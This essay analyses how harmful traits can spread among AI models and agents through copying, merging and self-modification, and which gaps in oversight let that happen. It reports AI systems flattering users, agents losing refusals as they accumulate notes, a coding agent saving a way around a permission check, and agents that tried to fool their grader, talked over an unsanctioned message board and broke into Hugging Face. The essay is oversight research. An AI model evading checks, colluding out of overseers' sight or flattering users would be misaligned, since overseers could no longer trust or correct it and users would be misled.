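Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out merging, the reuse of parts of earlier systems and communication between AI systems. It therefore fits a laboratory's self-improvement program better than a model hub. The model also mostly describes averages, and Harris notes that a population with nearly perfect average fitness may still be unsafe if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe.

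### Correction, and selection for helping people

A trait can meet every other condition and still fail to spread if people respond to it. They don't need to find every copy. In the 1% example, eliminating about one in eleven of the habit's carriers each round would cancel its advantage. OpenAI could quickly withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o because users had noticed the flattery and the company controlled every copy. With open weights, many people would have to learn about the trait and then act separately.

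People can also correct a population by supporting the systems that help them. Lo and Zhao ask when natural selection would then favour helpful behaviour by itself. In their model, a lineage of AI systems runs as many copies. In each cycle, a copy either uses part of its resources to help people or uses everything to make more copies. Occasionally, a failure of shared weights or infrastructure hits the whole lineage at once, and a copy survives only if people restore it or the lineage can restore itself. Helping slows the lineage's growth in normal cycles, but if people preferentially restore copies that helped, it also protects the lineage from being wiped out by a shared failure.

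When people offer restoration but no other reward, the share of helpful copies that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is

share = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + a) / (2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a failure in each cycle, and c is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. People restore a helpful copy with probability s, which must be above one half, and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The parameter a is the lineage's ability to restore itself relative to people's ability to restore it. The share is zero if the result is negative, and it can't exceed one.

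With a 2% chance of failure and a 5% penalty, the share is 40% if people always restore the right copies and the lineage can't restore itself. If people restore the right copies only 90% of the time, the share falls to about 28%, and below about 78% accuracy selection favours no helping at all. Even if people always restore the right copies, helping disappears once the lineage's own ability to recover exceeds about 41% of what people provide.

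Rewards in normal times make a large difference. If people target them accurately enough to make up for the growth a copy loses by helping, selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps. With 90% accuracy and a 5% loss of growth, a reward worth 6.25% of a copy's normal growth would be enough. This strengthens the argument from markets, since paying customers constantly provide such rewards. But the rewards must follow real benefit, because if customers pay for flattery, selection favours flattery in the same way.

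Agents still struggle to keep themselves running, so they probably have little ability to recover without people today. It is more doubtful that people direct their support to the AI systems that benefit others. People kept both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the racist GPT-4chan available after Hugging Face no longer offered them, regardless of whether the models had benefited anyone else. Lo and Zhao also note that judging AI behaviour takes effort while everyone shares the benefits, so people have an incentive to leave the judging to others. As the number of AI systems grows, limited human support can also be spread too thinly to matter.

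Some helpful behaviour may also not be enough, because the share that suits an AI lineage can be lower than the share people need to avoid decline. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, helpfulness reached the necessary level within ten human generations in 52% of runs. The runs differed only in when failures occurred. Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved. They show that competition need not work against people if people can tell which systems help them and act on it.

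### Harmful change in a single agent

An agent can also become less safe without any competition between variants. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that update themselves as they work, and called the harmful changes that result "misevolution". In one experiment, a coding agent worked through a set of software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. Its language model stayed the same. The researchers then asked the agent to write harmful programs, once without the summaries and once with them in its prompt. Adding the summaries lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%. Some of the effect may come from having a lot of coding advice in the prompt, but any agent that keeps such notes would have that too.

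An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in which an agent could see records of past actions and the feedback on them. Several leading models often repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even when it was wrong for the new situation. In one case, a medical agent responded to a user with a gunshot wound by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing. In a customer service example, an agent learned that refunds please customers and began offering them to people who had not asked.

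Models that trained on tasks they had generated also became less safe. One group of models alternated between inventing programming problems and solving them, and every model in it did worse on safety tests afterwards. When Shao and colleagues repeated this kind of training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten, safety declined gradually. After training on tasks based on its own failures, a computer-use agent lost its caution about phishing websites.

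These experiments had no population in which one variant could leave more descendants than another. In the Price equation, the harm therefore counts as change between parent and child, not as selection. Such change can also be much faster than selection. A habit with a slight copying advantage needs about 48 rounds to spread from 1% of a population to half, whereas the coding agent lost almost half its refusals in three rounds of work. If a firm ran ten thousand copies of that agent on similar problems, all of them might change in much the same way at once. Competition could then increase the harm if the firm kept the copies that finished the most work and those happened to be the ones that refused least.

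## Which gaps in oversight matter

A gap in oversight matters most here when it hides how components vary, what their descendants inherit or which ones people copy more, and when nobody could correct the problem even after finding it. Either condition alone is less serious. OpenAI missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update before release, but it controlled every copy and could replace them all within days. Nobody could recall GPT-4chan, but people knew it was racist and could avoid it. The merged model in the opening example meets both conditions, since nobody knows that it agrees too readily or could withdraw it if they did.

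The test leaves out many serious gaps. A gap that lets a criminal steal medical records may do far more damage than one that lets bad behavior spread among AI components, but the test excludes it because that gap would be just as dangerous if components never had descendants.

### Testing one model at a time

Developers do most of their testing before release, and a good result applies to one version of one model. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things an evaluator could examine: a system's present state, a single update, the whole series of updates, and the lineage that descends from the system. Release tests cover the present state and perhaps the latest update.

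Suppose a laboratory accepts an update if the rate at which the model refuses harmful requests falls by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. Twenty updates in a row could pass while the refusal rate falls from 99% to 79%. Comparing each version with the original would expose the decline, but a developer who builds on a stranger's model may not know what the original was.

Gong and colleagues also describe two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One keeps no record of it, while the other saves it as a reusable skill and gets a high score for the task. A later model then trains on records of the second agent's work. Testing only the agents' first answers would show no difference between them.

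European rules for the most capable models continue to apply after release. Companies can use the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign it must monitor their models continuously and update their safety reports as risks change. But these commitments concern a company's own model. If that model has open weights, the company can keep its report up to date while nobody tests the fine-tunes and merges that people run.

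Rana and Singh make a similar criticism of current frameworks in general. Regulators ask about a system's intended use, abilities, security and human oversight, but they can't tell from the answers when one system has become a population of lasting, modifiable agents. The letter contains no data, so this is their reading of the rules, not a finding about how companies behave.

### Modifications below the legal threshold

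The AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model and puts it on the European market. It doesn't specify when somebody who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. The Commission takes it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

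Few modifications come anywhere near that. A common estimate of training compute is

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Someone who fine-tunes all of its parameters would need 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of that. A fine-tune on 50 million tokens, which is already a large collection of customer-service chats, uses one 300,000th of the original computing, so it would take 100,000 such fine-tunes to reach the threshold. Yet Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken a model's refusals. The criterion measures the work that goes into a change, and a little work can have a large effect.

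Larger steps can also add up without making anyone a provider. If ten developers fine-tune one another's versions in turn, and each uses 4% of the original computing, they use 40% in total, but none comes close to the one-third threshold. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the guidelines leave open whether even one developer's successive modifications count together. Orrick advises developers to keep a running total in case they do.

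Merging, quantizing and rewriting a prompt involve practically no training, so they would never meet the computing criterion. Computing power is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that a particular merge had changed a model significantly, but somebody would first have to notice the change.

The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the criterion. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and says its approach may change. The official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists no later version. The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidelines aren't binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

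American state laws concentrate on the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That total includes the developer's later fine-tuning, so small steps can count together, but only for enormous models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires anyone to track a model's descendants.

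Hundreds of thousands of people publish fine-tunes, most of which do no harm and attract hardly any users. Making each author file documents with a regulator would cost a great deal and reveal little, so the high thresholds have a sensible purpose. But computing power is a poor guide to which fine-tunes will become common.

### Missing parents

To measure selection with the Price equation, an overseer needs to know which models have a trait and how many descendants each one leaves. Tests can show which models have the trait, but counting descendants requires records of descent, and the law does little to ensure that anyone keeps them.

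A modifier who stays below the threshold has no duty as a provider to document the new version, and, as Orrick notes, the AI Act doesn't require her to tell the original provider what she changed. Even a modifier who becomes a provider is exempt from most of the documentation duties if she releases the model under a free and open-source licence and it poses no systemic risk. She must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data she used. The exemption is based on the idea that publishing a model's parameters already makes it transparent. But the parameters only partly reveal a model's descent, because they don't include the names of its parent models.

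Lineages can also legally disappear from public view. Under the guidelines, an open-source licence must generally let people redistribute a modified model on different terms, including closed ones. A firm can therefore take a public model, alter it and publish nothing about the result. Even for published models, the Hugging Face census relied on developers to name the parent models, and a developer whose new licence breaks a parent's terms has a reason not to name it.

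Small gaps in these records compound. Suppose developers record each parent correctly 90% of the time and errors are independent. A chain of five parent-child links is then fully correct only 59% of the time. Merges are harder to trace because each has at least two parents. Three generations of two-parent merges create 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 links, which are all recorded correctly only 23% of the time.

Missing records also make correction harder. If five published models flatter their users, they may have inherited the behavior from one ancestor, or their makers may have used the same training data. Gong and colleagues warn that similar failures in several descendants don't prove transmission, and that finding the route requires both a record of origins and separate tests of the descendants. Overseers need to know the route to decide whether to warn everyone who built on the ancestor or everyone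 who used the data.

### Interactions that nobody sees whole

Components can affect one another without anybody copying or altering them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by the Brussels research centre CERRE in a series supported by Apple and Microsoft among others, describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Its score influences a second system's advice on anaesthetic doses and sets how readily a third raises the alarm on the ward. The fourth uses the alarm system's output to help allocate beds.

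The vendor of the risk system then releases a routine update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A given score now means something slightly different, so the alarm system may get worse at spotting patients in trouble even though nobody has changed it. None of the four systems has undergone a "substantial modification" under the AI Act, which would require a new assessment, yet the risk of the whole arrangement has changed. Each vendor can see only its own product, and the hospital would see how all four work together only if it thought to test them that way.

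The AI Act anticipates this problem. Providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after release and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. These duties start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for systems used as safety components in products such as medical devices. A rule on agents is already in force. According to Mayer Brown, it requires an agent that deals with people to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts. This helps customers find out who is responsible, but it doesn't create a record of what two companies' agents pass to each other.

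Even a single company can miss what its own agents send each other. In July 2026, some of the agents in OpenAI's test of hacking ability, the same test in which agents tried to fool their grader, broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another sent over 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

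OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this for weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to agents using a message board and decided that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident. It later rebuilt the affected system, which erased the board, although the people leading the response did not know the board existed. The evaluations resumed, and a new board had appeared by 8 July. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

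The company therefore had much of the evidence but didn't put it together in time. Different people saw a forbidden connection, an alert and an outage, and treated each as a separate fault. Reconstructing the events afterwards was also difficult. METR's data lacked a small part of the communication, and there was so much text that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One company held most of the records, but if the agents had belonged to five companies, investigators would have needed cooperation from all five.

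The incident shows that a firm can fail to notice material passing between its agents even when several employees have seen part of it. It doesn't show evolution. Agents passed on information, but METR did not measure whether any agent or method left more descendants because of a trait it carried. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced them, but this was a change in a model during training, with no competing lineages.

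### Failures too rare to find

Ruling out the rare failures that worry Müller and colleagues would take very many tests. If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the model could still fail up to about 300 times in a million tasks. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 tasks would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and a fine-tuned or merged version would need its own trials.

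This calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, which they often don't. AiNews, describing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own coding agents, reports that many of the behaviours the company looks for tend to appear only in long sessions with realistic tools. Reviewing complete records of such sessions catches more than testing before release, but only the company that runs the agent can do it.

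Release tests also affect which failures remain. A test of 10,000 trials will almost certainly expose a model that fails once in 1,000 tasks, but it will usually miss much rarer failures. A developer who rejects every model that fails the test will end up with models that fail rarely. This is an improvement, although the remaining failures may be just as severe.

However, rare failures probably have little effect on selection. If a model fails once in 100,000 tasks, most people who decide whether to copy it will never see it fail, so the failure has almost no effect on how many descendants the model leaves. The failure can still spread if the model is popular for other reasons. The exception is a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. Its bad behaviour would be rare in testing and common in use, and selection could favour that behaviour if users liked the results.

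### Who has to act

When responsibility is divided among many parties, everyone can end up waiting for somebody else to deal with a trait, even though the division doesn't hide it. In the opening example, the developer who fine-tuned the company's model stayed far below the threshold. The person who made the merge did no training, and the firm that built the agent assumed that a popular model was safe. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is whoever develops and uploads it, not the hub that hosts it.

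Orrick reads the rules as implying that the original provider stays responsible for modifications below the threshold, unless the modifier markets the model under her own name. This leaves responsibility with the party that may know least about the change. Orrick suggests contracts in which the modifier agrees to report changes, allow audits and compensate the provider for fines she causes. Such contracts suit open models much less than models licensed to known customers, because terms that restrict what people may do with a model can make the provider lose its open-source exemption. The Commission allows some proportionate safety restrictions, but a provider can't easily audit users it doesn't know.

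CERRE raises the case of a company that gives its staff a general-purpose agent, which then starts, on its own initiative, doing something the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. The Act makes a company the provider of a high-risk system when the company changes a system's intended purpose, but here nobody has decided to change it. CERRE considers the provision poorly suited to this case and asks for further guidance.

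### What ordinary law and practice already cover

A product lawyer or security engineer might reply that none of this requires a theory of evolution. Companies have long built products from other people's parts, and the seller is generally responsible for the result. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A company that builds a free component into a commercial product can be liable for a defect in that component even if the volunteer who wrote it is not. The firm with the email agent therefore has a reason to test the merged model, whichever models it was made from.

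Authorities also have powers they can use now. Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena in August as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. Ordinary security practice might also have prevented much of the damage. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the guardrails the company uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement after the event, but it suggests that the main failure was that OpenAI didn't apply known precautions to its internal tests.

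People can also correct open components without central control. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that programmers had built into a vast number of products. Its maintainers published a fix, and companies searched their systems for the affected versions. Nobody could recall the old copies, and some stayed in use for years, but most large companies had a strong reason to replace theirs.

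This argument works well where a product has an identifiable seller and a fault that its buyers dislike. That probably covers most of the harm AI components cause today, and nearly all of the harm from closed models. The argument is weaker for the flattering agent. The directive provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for slightly worse decisions after months of too much agreement, and customers who enjoy the agreement won't complain or leave. Companies could search for the Log4j flaw because it had a name and a list of affected versions, but they have neither for a habit spread through unrecorded merges. Even a successful lawsuit would correct only the defendant's product, not the merged model on the hub.

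### A ranking

For openly shared components, the gaps rank as follows, from most to least important. They all matter less for closed models, because the developer can usually observe and replace its own copies.

1. Poor records of descent. Without them nobody can count a model's descendants, tell inheritance from a shared cause or find the people to warn. The loss is also often permanent. Someone can test a surviving model years later, but may never find out which deleted model it came from.
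2. The lack of testing after release. A trait can go from rare to common while every test result on file remains correct. This ranks slightly lower because an overseer could still start testing popular models tomorrow, and a hub could respond by ranking the worst ones lower.
3. Interactions across company borders. No single party can see them or put a stop to them, and they could cause more immediate harm than anything else on the list. They rank third because there is little evidence so far that heritable traits spread this way. That would change if agents at different companies began exchanging prompts and memory files routinely.
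4. Divided responsibility. It delays correction but hides nothing, and contracts and product law already deal with part of it.
5. Legal thresholds. These matter mainly because they excuse most modifiers from keeping records and running tests. Lowering them would burden many harmless developers, and would still miss merges and prompts if the measure remained computing power.
6. Rare failures. They may well be the worst danger in a single powerful system, but they hardly affect which components people copy. A model that can tell when it is being tested would belong much higher.

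## How unintended selection could be detected

An unwanted trait can be common among AI components without selection being the cause, so before looking for selection, an overseer should check whether the system has what evolution needs. Rana and Singh wrote their five properties for this purpose, and the properties can be applied to an agent platform their letter mentions, Continual Harness. An agent on this platform rewrites its own prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory while acting in an environment during a single continuous run. It can also combine these changes with updates to the underlying model.

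| Property | Continual Harness, as Rana and Singh describe it |
|---|---|
| Creates new instances of itself | Partly: it revises its sub-agents, but they don't mention copies of the whole agent |
| Keeps prompts, memories or code in a form that later versions inherit | Yes within a run; afterwards only if someone starts another agent from the saved files |
| Varies them | Yes, by rewriting them and updating the model |
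| Selects among variants | Unclear: revisions may replace one another, but they mention no rival agents |
| Has access to outside systems | Depends on what the operator connects it to |

A single run is therefore one agent changing over time, much like the agents whose safety declined as they accumulated notes. If an operator started a hundred agents from the saved files and kept the ten that earned the most reward, the platform would host a population, even with the same software.

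The five properties give no indication of how strong selection is or which traits it favours. For that, somebody has to count.

### What to count

To detect unintended selection for a trait, an overseer needs a dated list of components, a record of each component's parents, a count of its descendants, and results from a test for that trait.

The list has to include components that have disappeared. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) identified 33,870 models on Hugging Face that others had used as a starting point, and 1,612 of them were gone. The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone had left 3,038 broken references. If people tend to delete models with a certain fault, a list of only the remaining models will make that fault look rarer and more successful than it was.

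Parentage is the weakest part of the public record. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face have a listed parent model. When two models are merged, the usual approach is to credit each parent with half a descendant.

Counts of a model's descendants should cover a fixed period, such as the year after publication, because older models have had more time to acquire them. A model's own downloads are a poor substitute for this count. Horwitz and colleagues found that for half of the models that had children, the descendants' combined downloads exceeded the model's own.

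The overseer has to use the same trait test on parents and children, and repeat it on each new group of models. Otherwise a change in the test will look like a change in the population. Even a consistent test can mislead her. If it misses a tenth of the models that flatter users, then a tenth of a flattering model's children will seem to have lost the trait even when all of them have it. Rare traits are even harder to measure. Suppose ten models in a thousand flatter users, and the test catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag about 59 models, only nine of which flatter users.

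### The Price equation, term by term

In the Price equation, the selection term is Cov(w, z) / W and the inheritance term is E(w × d) / W, where w is the number of descendants a model has and d is the change in the trait from parent to child. For a yes-or-no trait, z is 1 for a model that has it and 0 for one that doesn't. Harris derives the equation through an intermediate quantity, the trait's share after selection but before any change during inheritance. Using this quantity is also the easiest way to calculate the equation.

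Suppose 200 of 1,000 models flatter their users. Over a year, the flatterers leave an average of three descendants each, and the other models leave an average of two. Of the flatterers' descendants, 95% also flatter users, and none of the other descendants do.

| | Flatterers | Others | Share of flatterers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Descendants, classed by their parent's behaviour | 600 | 1,600 | 27.3% |
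| Descendants, classed by their own behaviour | 570 | 1,630 | 25.9% |

Selection adds 7.3 percentage points between the first row and the second, and imperfect inheritance removes 1.4 between the second and the third.

The formula gives the same result. The 1,000 models have 2,200 descendants, so the average, W, is 2.2. The covariance is the average of w × z, 600/1,000 = 0.6, minus the product of the two averages, 2.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. That leaves 0.16, and dividing by 2.2 gives 0.073. Only flatterers contribute to the second term, because only their descendants differ from them. They make up a fifth of the models and have three descendants each, 5% of which lack the trait, so the average of w × d is 0.2 × 3 × (−0.05) = −0.03. Dividing by 2.2 gives −0.014.

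If these rates continued, the flatterers' share would level off at 85%, where their advantage in copying is just enough to replace the descendants that no longer flatter.

Without knowing each model's parentage, the overseer would see only that the share of flatterers rose from 20% to 25.9%. The same rise could happen without selection. If every model left 2.2 descendants on average, and 7.4% of the descendants of non-flatterers picked up flattery from a popular set of training data, the new generation would again contain 570 flatterers. This is realistic, since models on Hugging Face tend to change in the same direction when people fine-tune them.

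A positive selection term means that flattering components left more descendants than other components. Further evidence is needed to show that flattery caused the difference, that the difference was more than chance, and that nobody intended it. Judging intent requires evidence about people. If the most copied flattering components were advertised for their warm tone, and developers say they picked them for it, the selection was deliberate, even if those developers later regret it.

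### When a trait rides along with a benchmark score

Developers say openly that they choose models by benchmark scores. A trait that happens to be common among high-scoring models will then spread even if it has no effect on anyone's choice. In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published the standard method for separating the two cases. They regress fitness on several traits at once:

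w / W = constant + β₁ × (flatters) + β₂ × (scores highly) + error

Each β, called a selection gradient, estimates how a trait affects the number of descendants when the other measured traits stay the same. The covariance in the Price equation also includes the effects of anything correlated with the trait.

The 1,000 models could break down as follows:

| | Flatterers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 150 models, 3.5 descendants each | 200 models, 3.5 descendants each |
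| Low score | 50 models, 1.5 descendants each | 600 models, 1.5 descendants each |

Flatterers still leave three descendants on average and other models two. But among models with similar scores, flattery makes no difference to the number of descendants, so β₁ is zero. β₂, the coefficient for a high score, is 2/2.2, or about 0.91. The covariance between flattery and high scores is 0.08. Multiplying this by β₂ gives the same rise of 7.3 percentage points as before, so selection for scores accounts for all of it.

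In either case, flattery would have spread without anyone choosing it, but the remedy depends on the cause. If flattery spread because it happens to accompany high benchmark scores, developers could add a test for it to the benchmark or look for high-scoring models that don't flatter. If it spread because people prefer models that flatter them, a better benchmark will help only to the extent that people use it to choose models.

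The regression can correct only for measured variables. A famous company's models may be more flattering because the company has more users to please, and more copied because it has a larger following. Comparing sibling models, which share a parent, removes some of these differences but not differences in their makers' fame.

Correcting for the score can also hide direct selection. On some leaderboards, people compare two answers and vote for the one they prefer. If they prefer flattering answers, flattery raises a component's score, and the higher score leads more developers to copy the component. A regression that holds the score constant would show no effect of flattery, although flattery caused the extra copying. The overseer therefore has to know how the score is produced before deciding whether to correct for it.

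An experiment would avoid most of these problems. A hub could make two versions of a model that differ only in how much they flatter, show each version to a random half of a group of developers, and compare how many in each half choose to build on it. The test would have to be private, because the hub could not recall the flattering version after publishing it.

### Luck when a few models get most of the copying

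How much the share of flatterers changes by chance depends on how evenly people copy the models. If people had picked the parent of each of the 2,200 new models at random from the original 1,000, the share would typically have changed by about 0.9 percentage points. A rise of 7.3 points would be more than eight times that, far too large to be due to chance.

Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 models have half of all the descendants, 110 each. If flattery has no effect on copying, an average of two of those ten will be flatterers. About a third of the time, three or more will be flatterers by luck, and each additional one raises the share by roughly five points. Chance would typically move the share by about six points, so the observed rise would not be unusual. Model hubs are probably more like this second case, because Kahana and colleagues found that a small number of models account for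 most downloads.

Such concentration can arise without selection. In a neutral copying model, each newcomer copies an existing item at random, regardless of its traits, and occasionally somebody invents a new one. Common items get copied more simply because there are more of them. In 2004 the anthropologists Alexander Bentley and Stephen Shennan and the geneticist Matthew Hahn showed that this process reproduces the very unequal popularity of first names, pottery designs and patents. A good fit doesn't prove that people copied at random, since other processes can produce similar patterns. But a test for selection has to start from a neutral model that also produces a few very common items.

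Price's model, which Horwitz and colleagues used for another purpose, is a suitable candidate for a neutral model. In it, newcomers mostly attach to whatever already has many descendants. It comes from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, not the George Price of the Price equation. It guessed the parents of particular models correctly only 2% to 9% of the time, because it uses no information about those models. But it produced family trees with a more realistic shape than simpler guesses did, which is what an overseer needs from a neutral model. She could generate thousands of such trees, assign flattery to the starting models at random, and see how often its share rises by 7.3 points.

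The best protection against mistaking luck for selection is to check whether the same pattern appears in many unrelated model families. If models that flatter users leave more descendants than their rivals in nine of ten families, chance alone would produce a result at least that strong only about 1% of the time. This figure assumes that the families are independent, which they might not be if a single change to the hub's ranking favoured such models in all of them.

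### Evolutionary activity and the neutral run

All these tests require somebody to have thought of flattery first. In the 1990s the philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard developed evolutionary activity statistics, which don't depend on naming a trait. Each component has a counter that goes up by one in every period when the component is present or used, so components that persist build up high counts. Bedau and Packard then track the average count over time and the rate at which new components pass a threshold that marks their persistence as more than chance.

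The threshold comes from a comparison run, which Bedau and his colleagues call a neutral shadow. Births, deaths and mutations happen in the same numbers and at the same times as in the real run, but a program picks at random which components reproduce and which disappear. Some components still persist by luck. If the counts are much higher in the real run than in the shadow, something other than luck is keeping components in use.

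An overseer of a program that breeds agents can carry out the neutral run. The designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, could have it choose parents without regard to their scores and see which changes to the agents' code still became common. If a trait spread equally well in both runs, selection on benchmark scores would not be the cause.

An overseer would have to simulate the history of a model hub, because nobody can rerun it. She might record which adapters appear in newly published models each month for three years. Then she would generate 1,000 artificial histories with the same number of new models and deletions and the same tendency to copy what is already popular. If one adapter's real count exceeded the highest count in 992 of those histories, luck would be an unlikely explanation. The simulation has to include the tendency to copy popular adapters, because otherwise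 every adapter that became popular early would appear to have an inherent advantage.

A high count doesn't show whether a component is harmful or why people keep it. They may like it, or a software library may install it by default. The statistics are most useful for screening, since they can narrow a million components to a few dozen worth testing. They can miss a harmful adapter that has just begun to spread, because its count will still be low.

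### Recovering lost parents

Most of these methods need records of descent, which most public models lack. Researchers can recover some of the missing links from the models themselves. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), Horwitz and colleagues observe that the fewer steps separate two models in a family tree, the closer their parameters tend to be. Their method, MoTHer, uses this distance to link models and uses the statistical distribution of their parameters to infer which came first. But on three real model families from Hugging Face, it identified the right parent only 33%, 19% and 51% of the time.

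Their own method does much better because it uses what they had learned about the hub. It goes through the models in order of upload, since the parent was older in 99.73% of the documented pairs. It treats exact duplicates and quantized copies as having no children, which was true of 99.41% of quantized copies. It also distinguishes two patterns that look alike by distance alone. When a developer saves a model repeatedly during training, each version should count as the child of the one before. When she trains many versions from the same starting point with different settings, they are siblings. The method separates the two patterns by timing, because models that are close in time are also close in their parameters in the first pattern but often not in the second.

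| Family | MoTHer | Everyone descends from the model with most children | Horwitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33% | 15% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19% | 25% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 51% | 37% | 85% |

The method relies heavily on its rule about quantized copies and duplicates. Without the quantization part, accuracy in the Llama family fell to 37%. The method also takes a merge's parents from documentation where it can, so these results don't test whether the parents can be recovered from parameters alone. The researchers could check their answers only against documented parents, so the method may do worse on models whose makers recorded nothing.

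An accuracy of 80% is enough to find the likely source of a fault, but it would distort the results of the Price equation. Suppose 20% of the 2,200 descendants in the earlier example are assigned to a random parent. The selection term falls from 7.3 to 5.8 points, because some of the flatterers' descendants are credited to other models. The inheritance term changes from −1.4 to about +0.1, because some flattering children appear to have parents that don't flatter. The overseer would conclude that selection was weaker than it was and that copies inherited flattery perfectly.

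Errors in identifying a model's parents are unlikely to be random, and systematic errors are worse than random ones. A method that assumes quantized copies have no children can't measure how many they have. If a method often chooses an early, well-known ancestor when it is uncertain, it will exaggerate how many descendants popular models leave. An overseer should therefore repeat her calculation using only documented parents and check whether the result holds.

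### Descent from behaviour alone

Researchers can't inspect the parameters of a model that is available only as an online service, but they can still compare what it writes with what other models write. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) borrowed a method from population genetics. They treated the beginning of a text as a gene and the ways a model continues it as variants of that gene. They asked each model to continue 128 beginnings, 32 times each. By this measure, two models are closely related if they tend to choose the same continuations. They then used a standard algorithm from biology to turn the distances between models into a tree.

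The method exactly recovered the family tree of five Mistral models with a known history when it used texts about maths. When the texts were about code, it found the right branches but put the root in the wrong place. It mostly grouped a larger set of 111 open and 45 closed models into the correct families. However, the algorithm puts every model at the tip of a branch, even those that are parents of others, because it comes from a field in which ancestors are usually extinct. The chat services of closed models add hidden text to each question, which changes the answers. The method also mixed up OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, which come from different makers but were trained on versions of the same web data.

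A newer method, TRACE-Edge, described in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, can identify which model is the parent. It works because fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and the model's children largely keep this effect. If two models both show the effect on a set of medical questions, but only one also shows it on a set of legal questions, that one is probably the child. When the method could use the original training examples, it found the right parent for 74% of the models, compared with about 17% for random guessing among seven models. But the researchers tested it on small family trees they had built themselves. The method also requires the user to know all the tasks that anyone might have trained on, and it can't handle merges or missing models.

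In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) test only whether two models are related. They look for multiple-choice questions to which the first model consistently gives an unusual wrong answer, then check whether the second makes the same mistakes. In one illustration with 40 such questions, a related model agreed with the original on 39 and an unrelated one on 10. On randomly chosen questions, the gap was much smaller, 32 to 21. Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly linked 1% of unrelated ones.

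That error rate is low for a dispute over a single model, but not for a census of a model's descendants. Suppose an overseer compares one ancestor with a million unrelated models and 1,000 true descendants. She would find 878 of the descendants, along with about 10,000 false matches, so only 8% of the models on her list would be true descendants. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody has altered a model to avoid detection, but a developer who has broken a licence has a reason to try.

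According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), most existing methods use rules of thumb to decide when two models are similar enough, with no statistical guarantee. An overseer measuring selection can tolerate uncertainty about individual pairs, as long as she knows how often her method is wrong and whether it is wrong more often for models with the trait.

### A study that someone could do now

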